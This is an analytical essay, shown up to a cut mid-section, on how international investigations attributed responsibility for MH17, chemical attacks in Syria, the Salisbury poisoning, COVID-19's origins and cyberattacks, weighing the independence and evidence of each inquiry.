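Russia says that an "interested party", the Netherlands, ran the investigation on evidence that Ukraine had fabricated, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). Russia could make a stronger objection without alleging forgery. It could say that a victim and one possible suspect ran the criminal inquiry and excluded the other suspect, which few courts would allow in a murder case. The Netherlands had lost more people than any other country and belonged to NATO. Ukraine was at war with the separatists, owned Buk missiles and had left its airspace open above 9.7 kilometres. It still chose who would lead the safety inquiry, sat on the criminal team and supplied that team with intercepted phone calls. Russia could comment on the safety report but had no seat on the criminal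 team.

This is a fair criticism of how the states set up the inquiries, but it weakens the finding about the warhead much less. The fragments came from the bodies and the wreckage, the recorders passed through Malaysian hands, and some of the warhead data came from the Russian manufacturer. Russian experts attended the progress meetings and could examine the investigation's material. The Board also had little to gain from protecting Ukraine, and it did not do so. It found that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close its airspace.

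The objection is stronger against the account of how the launcher arrived and who ordered it, because that account relied much more on the Ukrainian intercepts. Prosecutors checked the intercepts against phone mast records and photographs and videos of a launcher on the road, many of which local people had posted online. These checks make wholesale fabrication very unlikely, but they can't show that Ukraine handed over every relevant call.

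Russia also damaged its own case. It gave the Board a video of a radar screen instead of the raw data. Corlăţean accuses Russian authorities of submitting manipulated radar and satellite data and of promoting incompatible stories, including that a Ukrainian fighter shot down the airliner and that a Ukrainian Buk did.

A neutral country or ICAO could have led the safety inquiry from the start. This would have removed Russia's easiest argument with fairly few drawbacks, but Russia probably still would not have accepted the result. In May 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that it had asked ICAO's Council to conduct an independent investigation. Eighteen months later, according to ПРАЙМ, Zakharova called the Council politically biased and under Western control.

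## Chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury: naming who was responsible

The Dutch Safety Board could leave open who had fired at flight MH17 because police and prosecutors were working on that question. For much of the Syrian war, the experts who investigated chemical attacks had no police or prosecutors working alongside them. Governments let the experts establish that someone had used poison gas, but argued over whether to let them name the attacker.

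### The Ghouta mission

The UN secretary-general runs the oldest of the procedures. Under a 1987 General Assembly resolution, any member state can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the secretary-general, who may send experts to establish the facts, according to the *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The Security Council does not have to vote first, so no permanent member can veto a mission, but the experts still need permission to enter. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists chemical weapons investigations in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and then none until Syria in 2013.

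The Syrian government itself requested the 2013 mission to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. The experts, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, had just reached Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs on 21 August. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, gives an estimated death toll of 1,400. Within days the team was measuring rockets and taking blood and soil samples, and in September it reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin.

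Sellström's team had no authority to say who was responsible. But its report gave the compass bearings along which some of the rockets had arrived, and outsiders extended those lines on a map until they crossed at a Syrian army base. Critics answered that the rockets could not have flown that far. Because the team could not attribute the attack itself, it also could not correct other people's attempts to do so.

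Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and gave up the stockpile it declared. When reports of gas attacks continued, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014. It too could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. UNODA describes this mandate as unique among UN and OPCW investigations of chemical weapons. The mandate was for one year, and the Council renewed it for another in November 2016.

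Three people led the Mechanism. By 2017 they were Edmond Mulet of Guatemala, Judy Cheng-Hopkins of Malaysia and Stefan Mogl of Switzerland, so none came from a permanent member of the Council. They could not compel anyone to hand over documents or testify.

The panel's first report set out three grades of evidence that would support a finding. "Overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough to name a party. The panel classed anything weaker as insufficient and named nobody, as in five of its first nine cases. Over its two years it held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack, and Islamic State for two attacks with sulphur mustard.

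### Khan Shaykhun

The sarin attack took place on 4 April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria controlled by the Nusra Front, an armed group on the UN's terrorist list. About 100 people died and at least 200 others fell ill. Syria suggested that somebody had set off a small explosive charge on the road beside a 25-litre container of sarin. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) examined eight explanations and concentrated on this one and on a bomb dropped from an aircraft.

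Three institutes and two independent experts studied photographs and videos of the crater, which was about a metre and a half wide and half a metre deep. A metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes, although a charge big enough to make the crater would probably have pierced it with many fragments. The experts thought a heavy, liquid-filled bomb had fallen from a height, though they could not completely rule out a device on the ground. The crater also contained a filler cap of a kind that, according to information the Mechanism received, is found only on Syrian chemical bombs. But unidentified people had collected the metal from the crater, and the panel conceded that the lack of a chain of custody weakened it as evidence.

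The chemical evidence was much stronger. This type of sarin is made by mixing an alcohol with a precursor called DF. The OPCW had taken samples of Syria's DF in 2014, before the rest was destroyed. A laboratory later tested five of those samples and found the same impurity in all of them. The impurity forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that takes industrial skill to handle. Distilling the DF does not remove it. Samples from Khan Shaykhun also contained this impurity, along with two other impurities that appear when someone makes sarin from the Syrian stock.

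The panel concluded that the DF had very likely come from the Syrian government's supply. It could reach this conclusion because inspectors had kept reference samples three years earlier, when nobody had a reason to tamper with them.

The panel stressed that this showed only where the DF came from. To determine who had released the sarin, it relied on evidence about aircraft. Videos authenticated by forensic experts show bomb plumes over the town between 6.42 and 6.52 that morning. Syria's own logbooks recorded its jets in the air at the time, and one pilot said he had come within seven to nine kilometres of the town. A map from another source showed an aircraft about five kilometres away. A weapons expert calculated that a bomb could reach the town from such distances, depending on the plane's height and speed. The government also damaged its credibility by contradicting itself. It first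 said publicly that its air force had bombed the town around midday, but an air force representative later told investigators that the air force had not attacked the town that day.

Nobody found a record of the strike itself, but the panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. It called its evidence sufficient, the lowest grade that allowed it to name anyone.

### Russia's objections and the vetoes

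The Russian Federation (2017) called the report amateurish. It complained that the investigators had refused to go to Khan Shaykhun despite security guarantees, and that they had treated scrap metal with no chain of custody as proof. It also objected that they took no samples when they visited Shayrat, the airbase from which the jets had flown.

Mulet answered at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) that the UN's security department had warned of artillery fire and repeated air strikes around the town, and had advised that a deal with the armed groups there would not remove the danger. By then somebody had also filled the crater with concrete. Mulet said that one chemical bomb would have left little to find at Shayrat, a base covering ten square kilometres. He also said the investigators had found nothing at all to prove the Syrian claim that rebels had staged the attack.

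The reply about the town is convincing, but the one about the airbase is weaker. As Russia pointed out, Syria had declared a chemical weapons store at Shayrat in 2013, so inspectors knew at least one place to swab. A negative result would not have cleared the air force, but sampling would have taken little effort and would have deprived Russia of a good argument.

Russia also emphasized the hospital records, in which 57 of 247 patients appeared to have been admitted before the attack. The investigators did not look into this, but suggested that staff had kept poor records in the chaos or that someone had wanted the attack to look worse. Russia thought the early admissions were mistakes by people who had staged the attack. Interviews with hospital clerks might have explained the records, but anyone staging the attack would still have needed sarin that matched Syria's. Russia argued that a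 hostile state could have copied Syria's production methods, which Syria had described to the OPCW in 2013. That state would have needed an industrial plant and the intention to reproduce even the impurities, and Russia offered no evidence that any state had done so.

Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate three times. It cast the first veto on 24 October 2017, two days before the Security Council received the report, saying it wanted to read the findings before it voted on more time. It vetoed again on 16 and 17 November, and the Mechanism closed. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism* attributes the vetoes to Moscow's disappointment with the report, but this cannot fully explain the first one.

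The findings stood, and the panel had been willing to reopen cases if new information arrived. By ending the Mechanism, Russia made sure that the panel could never do so, even to address the gaps in its work on Khan Shaykhun.

### A team that no single state could veto

No member of the OPCW has a veto. In the spring of 2018, 65 states requested a special conference, and in June it voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could give anyone that power. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, explained in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that members would never have agreed to give the staff that power for every country. Outside Syria, members must decide case by case, although a state can ask the OPCW to support its own investigation.

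Arias created the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in June 2019. The team states a finding when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it is true. Many UN inquiries use this standard, which is well short of criminal proof, and some lawyers place it below "more likely than not". The team can't convict anyone, which is up to courts, or rule that a state broke the convention, which is up to the OPCW's members. The Mechanism had three grades, but the team applies a single threshold, so its conclusions don't show at a glance whether the evidence barely met the threshold or easily exceeded it.

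Its fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, shows how the team works. It examined an attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, north of the city of Hama, where chlorine injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They hired nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the case before, and simulated over 40,000 paths the gas cylinder might have taken as it fell.

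The investigators also tested two versions of the claim that the attack was staged. In one, somebody released a chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier strike, so the victims were really ill. In the other, somebody planted an empty commercial cylinder and the victims were acting. Separating the two versions helped them decide what to look for. Chemists examined the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so it could vouch for those eight years but not for the six months before. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of an elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder.

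| Date of attack | Place | Chemical | Responsible | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | OPCW team |
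| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Syrian government | OPCW team |
| 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin on the 24th and 30th, chlorine on the 25th | Syrian government | OPCW team |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian government | OPCW team |
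| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian government | OPCW team |

Al-Bab (2020) quotes the team's account of the second Ltamenah attack, in which a helicopter dropped a cylinder through the roof of the local hospital. The team's findings led to a 90-day deadline for Syria to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria ignored the deadline, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members took away its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

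### The dispute over Douma

The Douma case did the most damage to the OPCW's reputation. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after the attack, before any inspector had reached the town. A later finding that no attack had happened would have been very embarrassing for the three governments, and critics argue that this influenced the OPCW's investigation.

In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Internal documents then leaked, including an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that the report left out a June 2018 meeting with toxicologists in Germany. According to a strongly partisan Transcend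 Media Service article, *‘Highly Protected’*, the toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths, and the final report's timeline did not mention the trip.

Arias answered in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that Whelan had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. In his view, both had refused to accept that the evidence did not support them. This may explain why their opinions did not prevail, but not why readers learned of the toxicologists from a leak. In 2019 the OPCW could have printed the dissenting views beside its finding, as the Dogger Bank admirals did with their dissenter's, or published them with its replies, as the Dutch Safety Board did with Russia's objections.

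The Investigation and Identification Team later reviewed the case for two years and consulted a different toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people it could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. This review supports the finding better than Arias's remarks about the two inspectors do. But it came from the same organisation, so people who distrusted the first report had little reason to trust this one.

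### What inspectors found after Assad fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024. Two months later, the new president promised the OPCW full access. In September 2025, Syrian officials gave the Investigation and Identification Team records relevant to Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had cooperated with the team. The team still did not visit the town because of security and practical problems, and its experts thought little would be left to find there after nine years.

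*Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (Arias, 2026) reports that OPCW inspectors checking Syria's old weapons declaration found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that May. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026). The Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and that in early November its staff identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By October the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

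The weapons show that Assad's government kept chemical munitions after claiming to have given them all up, which removes one of its main defences. They are weaker evidence about any particular attack, since a matching rocket does not show who fired the one at Ghouta. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, argues that the bombs and a chemical recovered with them strengthen the link between the state programme and the attacks at Ghouta and Ltamenah. This is plausible, but the OPCW has not made that finding. Neither the Mechanism nor the OPCW team has named a culprit for Ghouta, because both took their cases from the Fact-Finding Mission, which began only in 2014.

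By the end of November 2026, the OPCW had announced nothing that contradicted an earlier attribution. If the documents include the air force's orders for 4 April 2017, they could show which aircraft bombed Khan Shaykhun. The new government gains from exposing its predecessor, as Yeltsin's did in the Korean airliner case, so the bombs that inspectors found for themselves are more persuasive than documents it has chosen to release. The government has also lost evidence. When inspectors visited sites around Aleppo in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders that Syria had reported at one of them had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

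More than 100 other places may have been involved in the programme, and by May inspectors had visited just over 20. Israel bombed known chemical weapons stores after Assad fell, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. In June, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July because of a "change in circumstances".

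### Salisbury and the joint inquiry that Britain refused

In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. The British government blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

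On 16 March Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in checking the British laboratory's work, rather than demanding a challenge inspection in Russia. OPCW experts collected their own samples in Salisbury, including blood from the victims, and sent them to designated laboratories, which must regularly pass the organisation's tests. Four of these laboratories reported results, according to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018).

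The OPCW reported on 12 April that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and it sent the report to all member states at Britain's request. The public summary gave neither the chemical's name nor any view on who had used it, but it described the substance as almost free of impurities. Investigators had used impurities to link the sarin at Khan Shaykhun to samples from Syria's stock. The Salisbury poison had hardly any to compare, and the OPCW had no Russian sample to compare it with because Russia had never declared a Novichok.

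Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different agent, which he associated with Western armies. The OPCW's director-general explained that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared that sample to check the outside laboratories' work, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury.

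While the laboratories were still working, Russia called a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council and proposed a joint investigation with Britain. On 4 April, six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained (Security Council Report, 2018). It needed 28 votes to pass, two-thirds of the council's 41 members. China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

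Russia's reason was that it had been accused but nobody had invited it to take part in the OPCW's work. The British delegation called the proposal "perverse" and "a diversionary tactic", The Irish Times reported. The UK government also objected that Russia had demanded the meeting before the OPCW had finished its work.

Both sides counted the abstentions in their favour. The Russian ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, said that more than half the council had refused to support Britain and the United States, while Britain pointed out that Russia had won only six votes. India's abstention doesn't fit either account very well. A commentator quoted by The Wire read it as both opposition to the joint inquiry and a hint that Western governments should have waited for the OPCW's results before acting.

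Britain had better reasons to refuse a joint investigation than its language suggested. A joint team would have wanted to question the Skripals, and Britain believed that Russia had just tried to kill them. The team would also have wanted to see the intelligence that Britain was using to accuse the Russian state. The OPCW had not examined that intelligence. A British public inquiry later drew on similar intelligence, partly in closed hearings, and concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

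Britain could have proposed that Russian experts observe the laboratory work on the Salisbury samples, while keeping the witnesses and the intelligence to itself. Russian experts had played a similar role in 1993, when they watched French technicians read the Korean airliner's tapes but did not run the investigation.

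## The WHO–China joint study of the origins of COVID-19

Britain refused to investigate the Salisbury poisoning jointly with Russia, the state it accused. Three years later, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, worked with China to study how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The first known patients had fallen ill in December 2019 in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A market there sold some wild-animal products, and an institute in the city studied bat coronaviruses. The virus could have come from an infected animal or from a laboratory accident. Either origin would have embarrassed the Chinese government, which controlled nearly all the evidence.

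### A mandate to find an animal source

In May 2020 WHO's member states passed a resolution at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly. They asked the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to work with countries to "identify the zoonotic source of the virus" (the animal it came from) and how it reached people. The request did not mention laboratories. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food safety scientist who led the international side of the study, later cited the resolution when reporters asked why the team had looked less closely at laboratories (WHO, *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19*, 2021).

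Two WHO experts went to China in July 2020 to settle the terms of reference. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) reports that China arranged a video conference for them with coronavirus researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The terms divided the work into two phases. Chinese scientists would first carry out short studies in and around Wuhan. A joint team would then review the results and plan longer studies, so the foreign experts would mostly be checking work that Chinese scientists had already done.

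*U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (Nebehay, 2020) reports that the United States objected in November that WHO had not negotiated the study's terms transparently and that they did not match the World Health Assembly's mandate. A Wall Street Journal passage in the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘When, where and how’* says that China had secured a veto over participants. The joint report, which WHO (2021) published the following March, describes the same step more mildly, saying that WHO sent Beijing a list of ten experts and Beijing replied two weeks later that it had no objection.

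### Seventeen members on each side

The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. Only ten of the international members were outside experts, each from a different country. The other seven were experts and support staff from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Ben Embarek led the team with Liang Wannian, a professor at Tsinghua University who had also managed two earlier WHO visits for the Chinese government. Three working groups covered human cases, virus genetics, and animals and the environment, and each had one Chinese and one foreign head.

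Under the team's rules, all members had an equal say and reached all conclusions jointly. But attendance at the meetings was less balanced than the membership. Ben Embarek told Science magazine that 30 to 60 Chinese colleagues attended, many of them not scientists, and that "politics was always in the room" (Science's *‘Politics was always in the room.’* (2021)).

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The international members were in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021. They spent the first two weeks in quarantine, working by video. In the last two weeks, they met their Chinese colleagues in person and made prearranged visits to hospitals, markets, disease control centres and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Peter Daszak, the American head of the animal group, said the Chinese authorities had not refused any of the team's requests to visit sites or meet people, according to the BMA's *The mission*.

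The visit produced much new information. Chinese scientists shared results from 923 swabs taken around the Huanan seafood market, 73 of which had tested positive. The team mapped the market's vendors, traced some of their suppliers back to wildlife farms, and matched virus genomes to what patients had said about their movements. Ben Embarek argued, probably correctly, that the report would have been very short without close cooperation.

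The team had much less success with individual patient records. China had identified 174 people in and around Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, the Australian member, told Reuters that the team had asked for these patients' "line listings", which are standard in outbreak investigations. They normally omit names but show what investigators asked each patient, the answers and how investigators analysed them. The team got only a summary, according to Business Recorder's *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data*. In the joint report, members wrote that they had too little time to analyse these patients' data in depth, and recommended a full joint review.

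Liang denied that China had held anything back. In the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), a transcript of his press conference, he said that both sides had analysed the same information in Wuhan, although Chinese law did not allow anyone to photograph some of it or take it away. He added that patients had to consent before others could share their data, and that nobody could expect experts to read hundreds of thousands of documents. These arguments are reasonable for a large archive of medical files, but they are a weak explanation for withholding an anonymised list of 174 people, which foreign experts could have read in Wuhan without copying.

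One patient's full record might have settled when he first had COVID-19 and whether he was linked to the Huanan market. The patient, a 62-year-old man, had a mild respiratory illness on 1 December and a confirmed case of COVID-19 later that month. A Chinese panel decided that the first illness was something else, so the official earliest case became a patient who fell ill on 8 December and had not been to the market. The joint report states that the 62-year-old had no reported contact with the market, though his wife did. A WHO advisory group later described his case as linked to the market and suggested that the panel might have overlooked his early symptoms.

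The team also relied on Chinese reviewers in its search for cases from before December. Staff at 233 Wuhan health institutions went through 76,253 records of fever and respiratory illness from October to early December 2019 and picked out 92 possible cases. A second Chinese panel rejected all 92. Blood tests on 67 of the patients were negative, but more than a year had passed and their antibodies could have faded. The joint team acknowledged that strict criteria might have excluded milder cases and asked for another review. The visitors to Wuhan had no chance to reconstruct the list of cases themselves, as the outside scientists at Sverdlovsk had done with the list of victims.

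The Associated Press later reported that Liang had organised market workers to tell the visitors that nobody there sold live wildlife, and that he had cut recent photographs of wildlife at the market from the report (ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins*). Genetic material in swabs from early 2020 has since shown that animals susceptible to the virus were at the market before it closed. If the AP's account is right, China also obstructed the search for an animal source, which the team thought was the most likely explanation.

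### How the team ranked four explanations

The team considered four ways the virus could have reached people and rated each on a five-step scale. It rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct infection from the original host "possible to likely", frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The members called this an arbitrary opinion scale and did not assign probabilities to the steps.

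They also applied it unevenly. Chinese scientists had tested more than 80,000 animal samples without finding the virus, but the team still ranked the animal routes highest because earlier coronaviruses had reached people that way. Members wrote that contamination of frozen food from an animal host was very improbable and that spread by this route in 2019 would have been "extraordinary", but they still rated the route possible. This explanation suited China, because frozen food could have brought the virus from abroad.

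To argue against a laboratory accident, the team cited the lack of any record of a closely related virus in a laboratory before December 2019. It also wrote that the three relevant Wuhan laboratories were well managed, that their staff had reported no suspicious illness, and that antibody tests on workers were negative. Much of this information came from the laboratories themselves. Ben Embarek told reporters that the team had not done "a full investigation or audit" and had based its view on long discussions with staff and managers. Such discussions could justify looking elsewhere first, but not a rating as confident as "extremely unlikely".

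### How the members agreed on the wording

When the report came out in March 2021, Ben Embarek said the team had reached its ratings by argument and consensus. But in a documentary that the Danish channel TV2 broadcast that August, he said the Chinese researchers had at first wanted no mention of laboratories at all, and that the two sides were still arguing about it 48 hours before the mission ended. His Chinese counterpart finally agreed to include the subject "on the condition we didn't recommend any specific studies to further that hypothesis", according to China Digital Times' *WHO Probe Leader Says Chinese Pressure Blocked Research Into Lab Accident Theory*. When the interviewer asked whether China had required the words "extremely unlikely", he replied that this was the category the team had chosen in the end.

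According to the Global Times, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the Danish channel had distorted his remarks and that the Washington Post had mistranslated them. WHO denied that its position had changed. But the joint report is consistent with his account of the bargain. It proposed follow-up studies for the first three explanations, but for the laboratory explanation it suggested only routine reviews of high-security laboratories worldwide and attention to any new evidence.

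Ben Embarek also said that a laboratory worker who caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples would be counted under direct infection from an animal, one of the explanations the team considered likely. Many readers would have called this a laboratory accident and assumed that the team had almost ruled it out.

Members may have voted as well. US Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in ‘ugly’ meeting* quotes an email in which Daszak refers to a "poll". The advocacy group describes this as a vote by 17 Chinese and ten international members, supervised by Chinese authorities. A vote would not contradict Ben Embarek's account, since groups often poll their members before agreeing on a text. But if only the ten outside experts voted on the international side, the Chinese members had a clear majority.

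Unlike the Dogger Bank report, the joint report recorded no dissent. Ben Embarek said in March that the team would have published separate views if it had failed to agree, but he thought two or three sets of opinions would have weakened the report. After his August interview, the single text looked weaker than separate opinions would have, because readers could not tell how far the rating reflected the evidence rather than what the Chinese members would sign.

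### Members with a stake in the result

Daszak headed EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had worked for years with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. A finding that the institute had caused the pandemic would have badly damaged his organisation too. WHO collected declarations of interest from the international members, decided that none of the declared interests interfered with the team's independence, and shared the declarations within the team. Daszak's experience was useful for tracing animal viruses, but he could have contributed it as a witness, or as a member who took no part in the judgment on laboratories. The medical journal The Lancet set up a separate task force on the origins, which Daszak led at first. Its organisers closed it in September 2021 because of concerns about bias, according to The BMJ.

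Critics paid less attention to the Chinese members' position, perhaps because nobody expected them to be neutral. Liang said that he and Feng Zijian, the Chinese head of the group on human cases, had worked on China's response to the epidemic from the start. They were now helping to judge whether officials had missed earlier cases. The AP reported in 2024 that scientists in China were still under heavy pressure over the subject of the virus's origins. The rule that members served in a personal capacity could not protect anyone who disagreed with the government.

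### Reactions and the refused second phase

On the day the report appeared, Tedros said that the team had described difficulties in getting raw data, that its assessment of a laboratory accident was not extensive enough, and that "all hypotheses remain on the table" (UN News' *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (2021)). He offered to send specialists to investigate further. John Mackenzie, a virologist who had led a similar mission on the SARS virus in 2003, thought Tedros should have defended his own team, according to The Nation Thailand's *WHO origin hunters push back as report assailed from all sides*. Tedros had helped to negotiate the terms he now found inadequate, but his statement carried more weight than a rival government's complaint because he was criticising work done in his agency's name.

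The United States and 13 other governments, most of them American allies, said that the experts had "lacked access to complete, original data and samples" and called for an analysis free from interference. China welcomed the report and, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021), saw the findings as vindication. Chinese experts stressed that the Chinese part of a global study was complete and that the search should now widen to other countries.

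In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan, according to Mannix's *WHO's Wuhan team fears time is short to find answers*, in which members of the joint team warned that crucial clues might soon disappear. China said it was not rejecting cooperation altogether, but it told WHO in a letter obtained by the AP that future missions should take place elsewhere. The first report had left the records on the 174 patients for later joint review, and because China refused the second phase, the team never got them.

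Chinese scientists carried out one of the joint study's recommendations on their own. They tested 43,850 samples taken from Wuhan blood donors before the recognised outbreak and reported that none contained antibodies to the virus.

### The advisory group and the missing records

In November 2021, Tedros set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, a standing body of 27 experts from many countries who served in a personal capacity. At least six of them had worked on the joint study. WHO did not need the Chinese government to co-write the group's reports. The group could review evidence and question scientists, but it had no power to make a government hand anything over.

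After 52 meetings, the group published its main findings in June 2025, in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

| Explanation | Joint study, 2021 | Advisory group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infection through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | An animal origin, direct or through another species, is the best supported; no source animal identified |
| Direct infection from the original host | Possible to likely | As above |
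| Frozen food | Possible | No new evidence in its favour since 2022 |
| Laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | Impossible to assess without more information, so neither ruled out nor proved |
| Deliberate manipulation, then an accident | Not considered | Not supported by the scientific evidence |

The group had no raw data from any source. It listed three things that it knew existed but had not received from China: more than 500 virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and where they came from, and records from the city's laboratories, including staff health files and safety documents. In 2021 the joint team had counted the good health of laboratory staff as evidence against an accident, but four years later WHO was still asking for the files that could confirm that they had been healthy.

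WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the origins, but did not receive everything it needed. Without those data, the group could not check intelligence agencies' claims about a laboratory accident any better than it could check the laboratories' denials.

Three members of the group, from China, Russia and Cambodia, kept their names off the report, as did a fourth, Carlos Morel, who resigned two weeks before publication. The report does not give their reasons. The Chinese member, Yang Yungui, had jointly led the genetics group in 2021. His objection did not stop the other 23 members from publishing. In a later Nature article, *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members again wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal origin. A critic quoted by IPS (2025) complained that the report added almost nothing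 to what a few independent investigators had already found.

That criticism is fair about new facts, but the group did correct an important judgment. Neither body had the records needed to assess the laboratories, but the joint team gave a confident rating, while the advisory group wrote that it could not assess the question. The change probably owes something to both the group's membership and four more years of public argument. In 2021, equal numbers of Chinese and international experts had given China a say over the wording without securing the patient records. The more independent advisory group could write more freely but got no better access. It never investigated in Wuhan, and for the early patients it still had to rely largely on what China had shown the joint team.

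## Attributing cyberattacks: evidence that can be forged or kept secret

The victim of a cyberattack starts with more evidence than the experts who went to Wuhan had, because it owns the damaged computers. But the attackers also controlled those computers and may have planted clues that point to somebody else.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes several things an investigator may be trying to identify, such as the machine that launched the attack, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Identifying any of them involves some factual uncertainty, and identifying the responsible party also raises legal and political questions.

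### How investigators identify an attacker

| Evidence | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The same people made an earlier attack program | Attackers copy another group's code |
| Servers and network addresses | Where the attackers rented or controlled machines | They route traffic through hacked devices in another country |
| Timing | The attackers' working hours, and so their time zone | They work at night or schedule the attack |
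| Mistakes | A personal email address, a reused password, a language setting | They make a "mistake" on purpose |
| Secret intelligence | Who gave the orders | Sources may lie, and outsiders cannot check a government's account of it |

Code is weak evidence by itself because hackers borrow it from one another. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of an American network company, notes that unconnected groups may use code from the same source, and that some copy a rival's features to mislead analysts. In 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks other hackers had built one of them into WannaCry, an attack that the United States and Britain later blamed on North Korea.

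Investigators therefore look for several independent clues that agree. A forger can easily fake one clue, but keeping all of them consistent over years of operations is much harder.

### The false trail at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of the malware resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group that the US government links to North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, got access to an infected server at a hotel near the Games and published its findings on its research site, Securelist.

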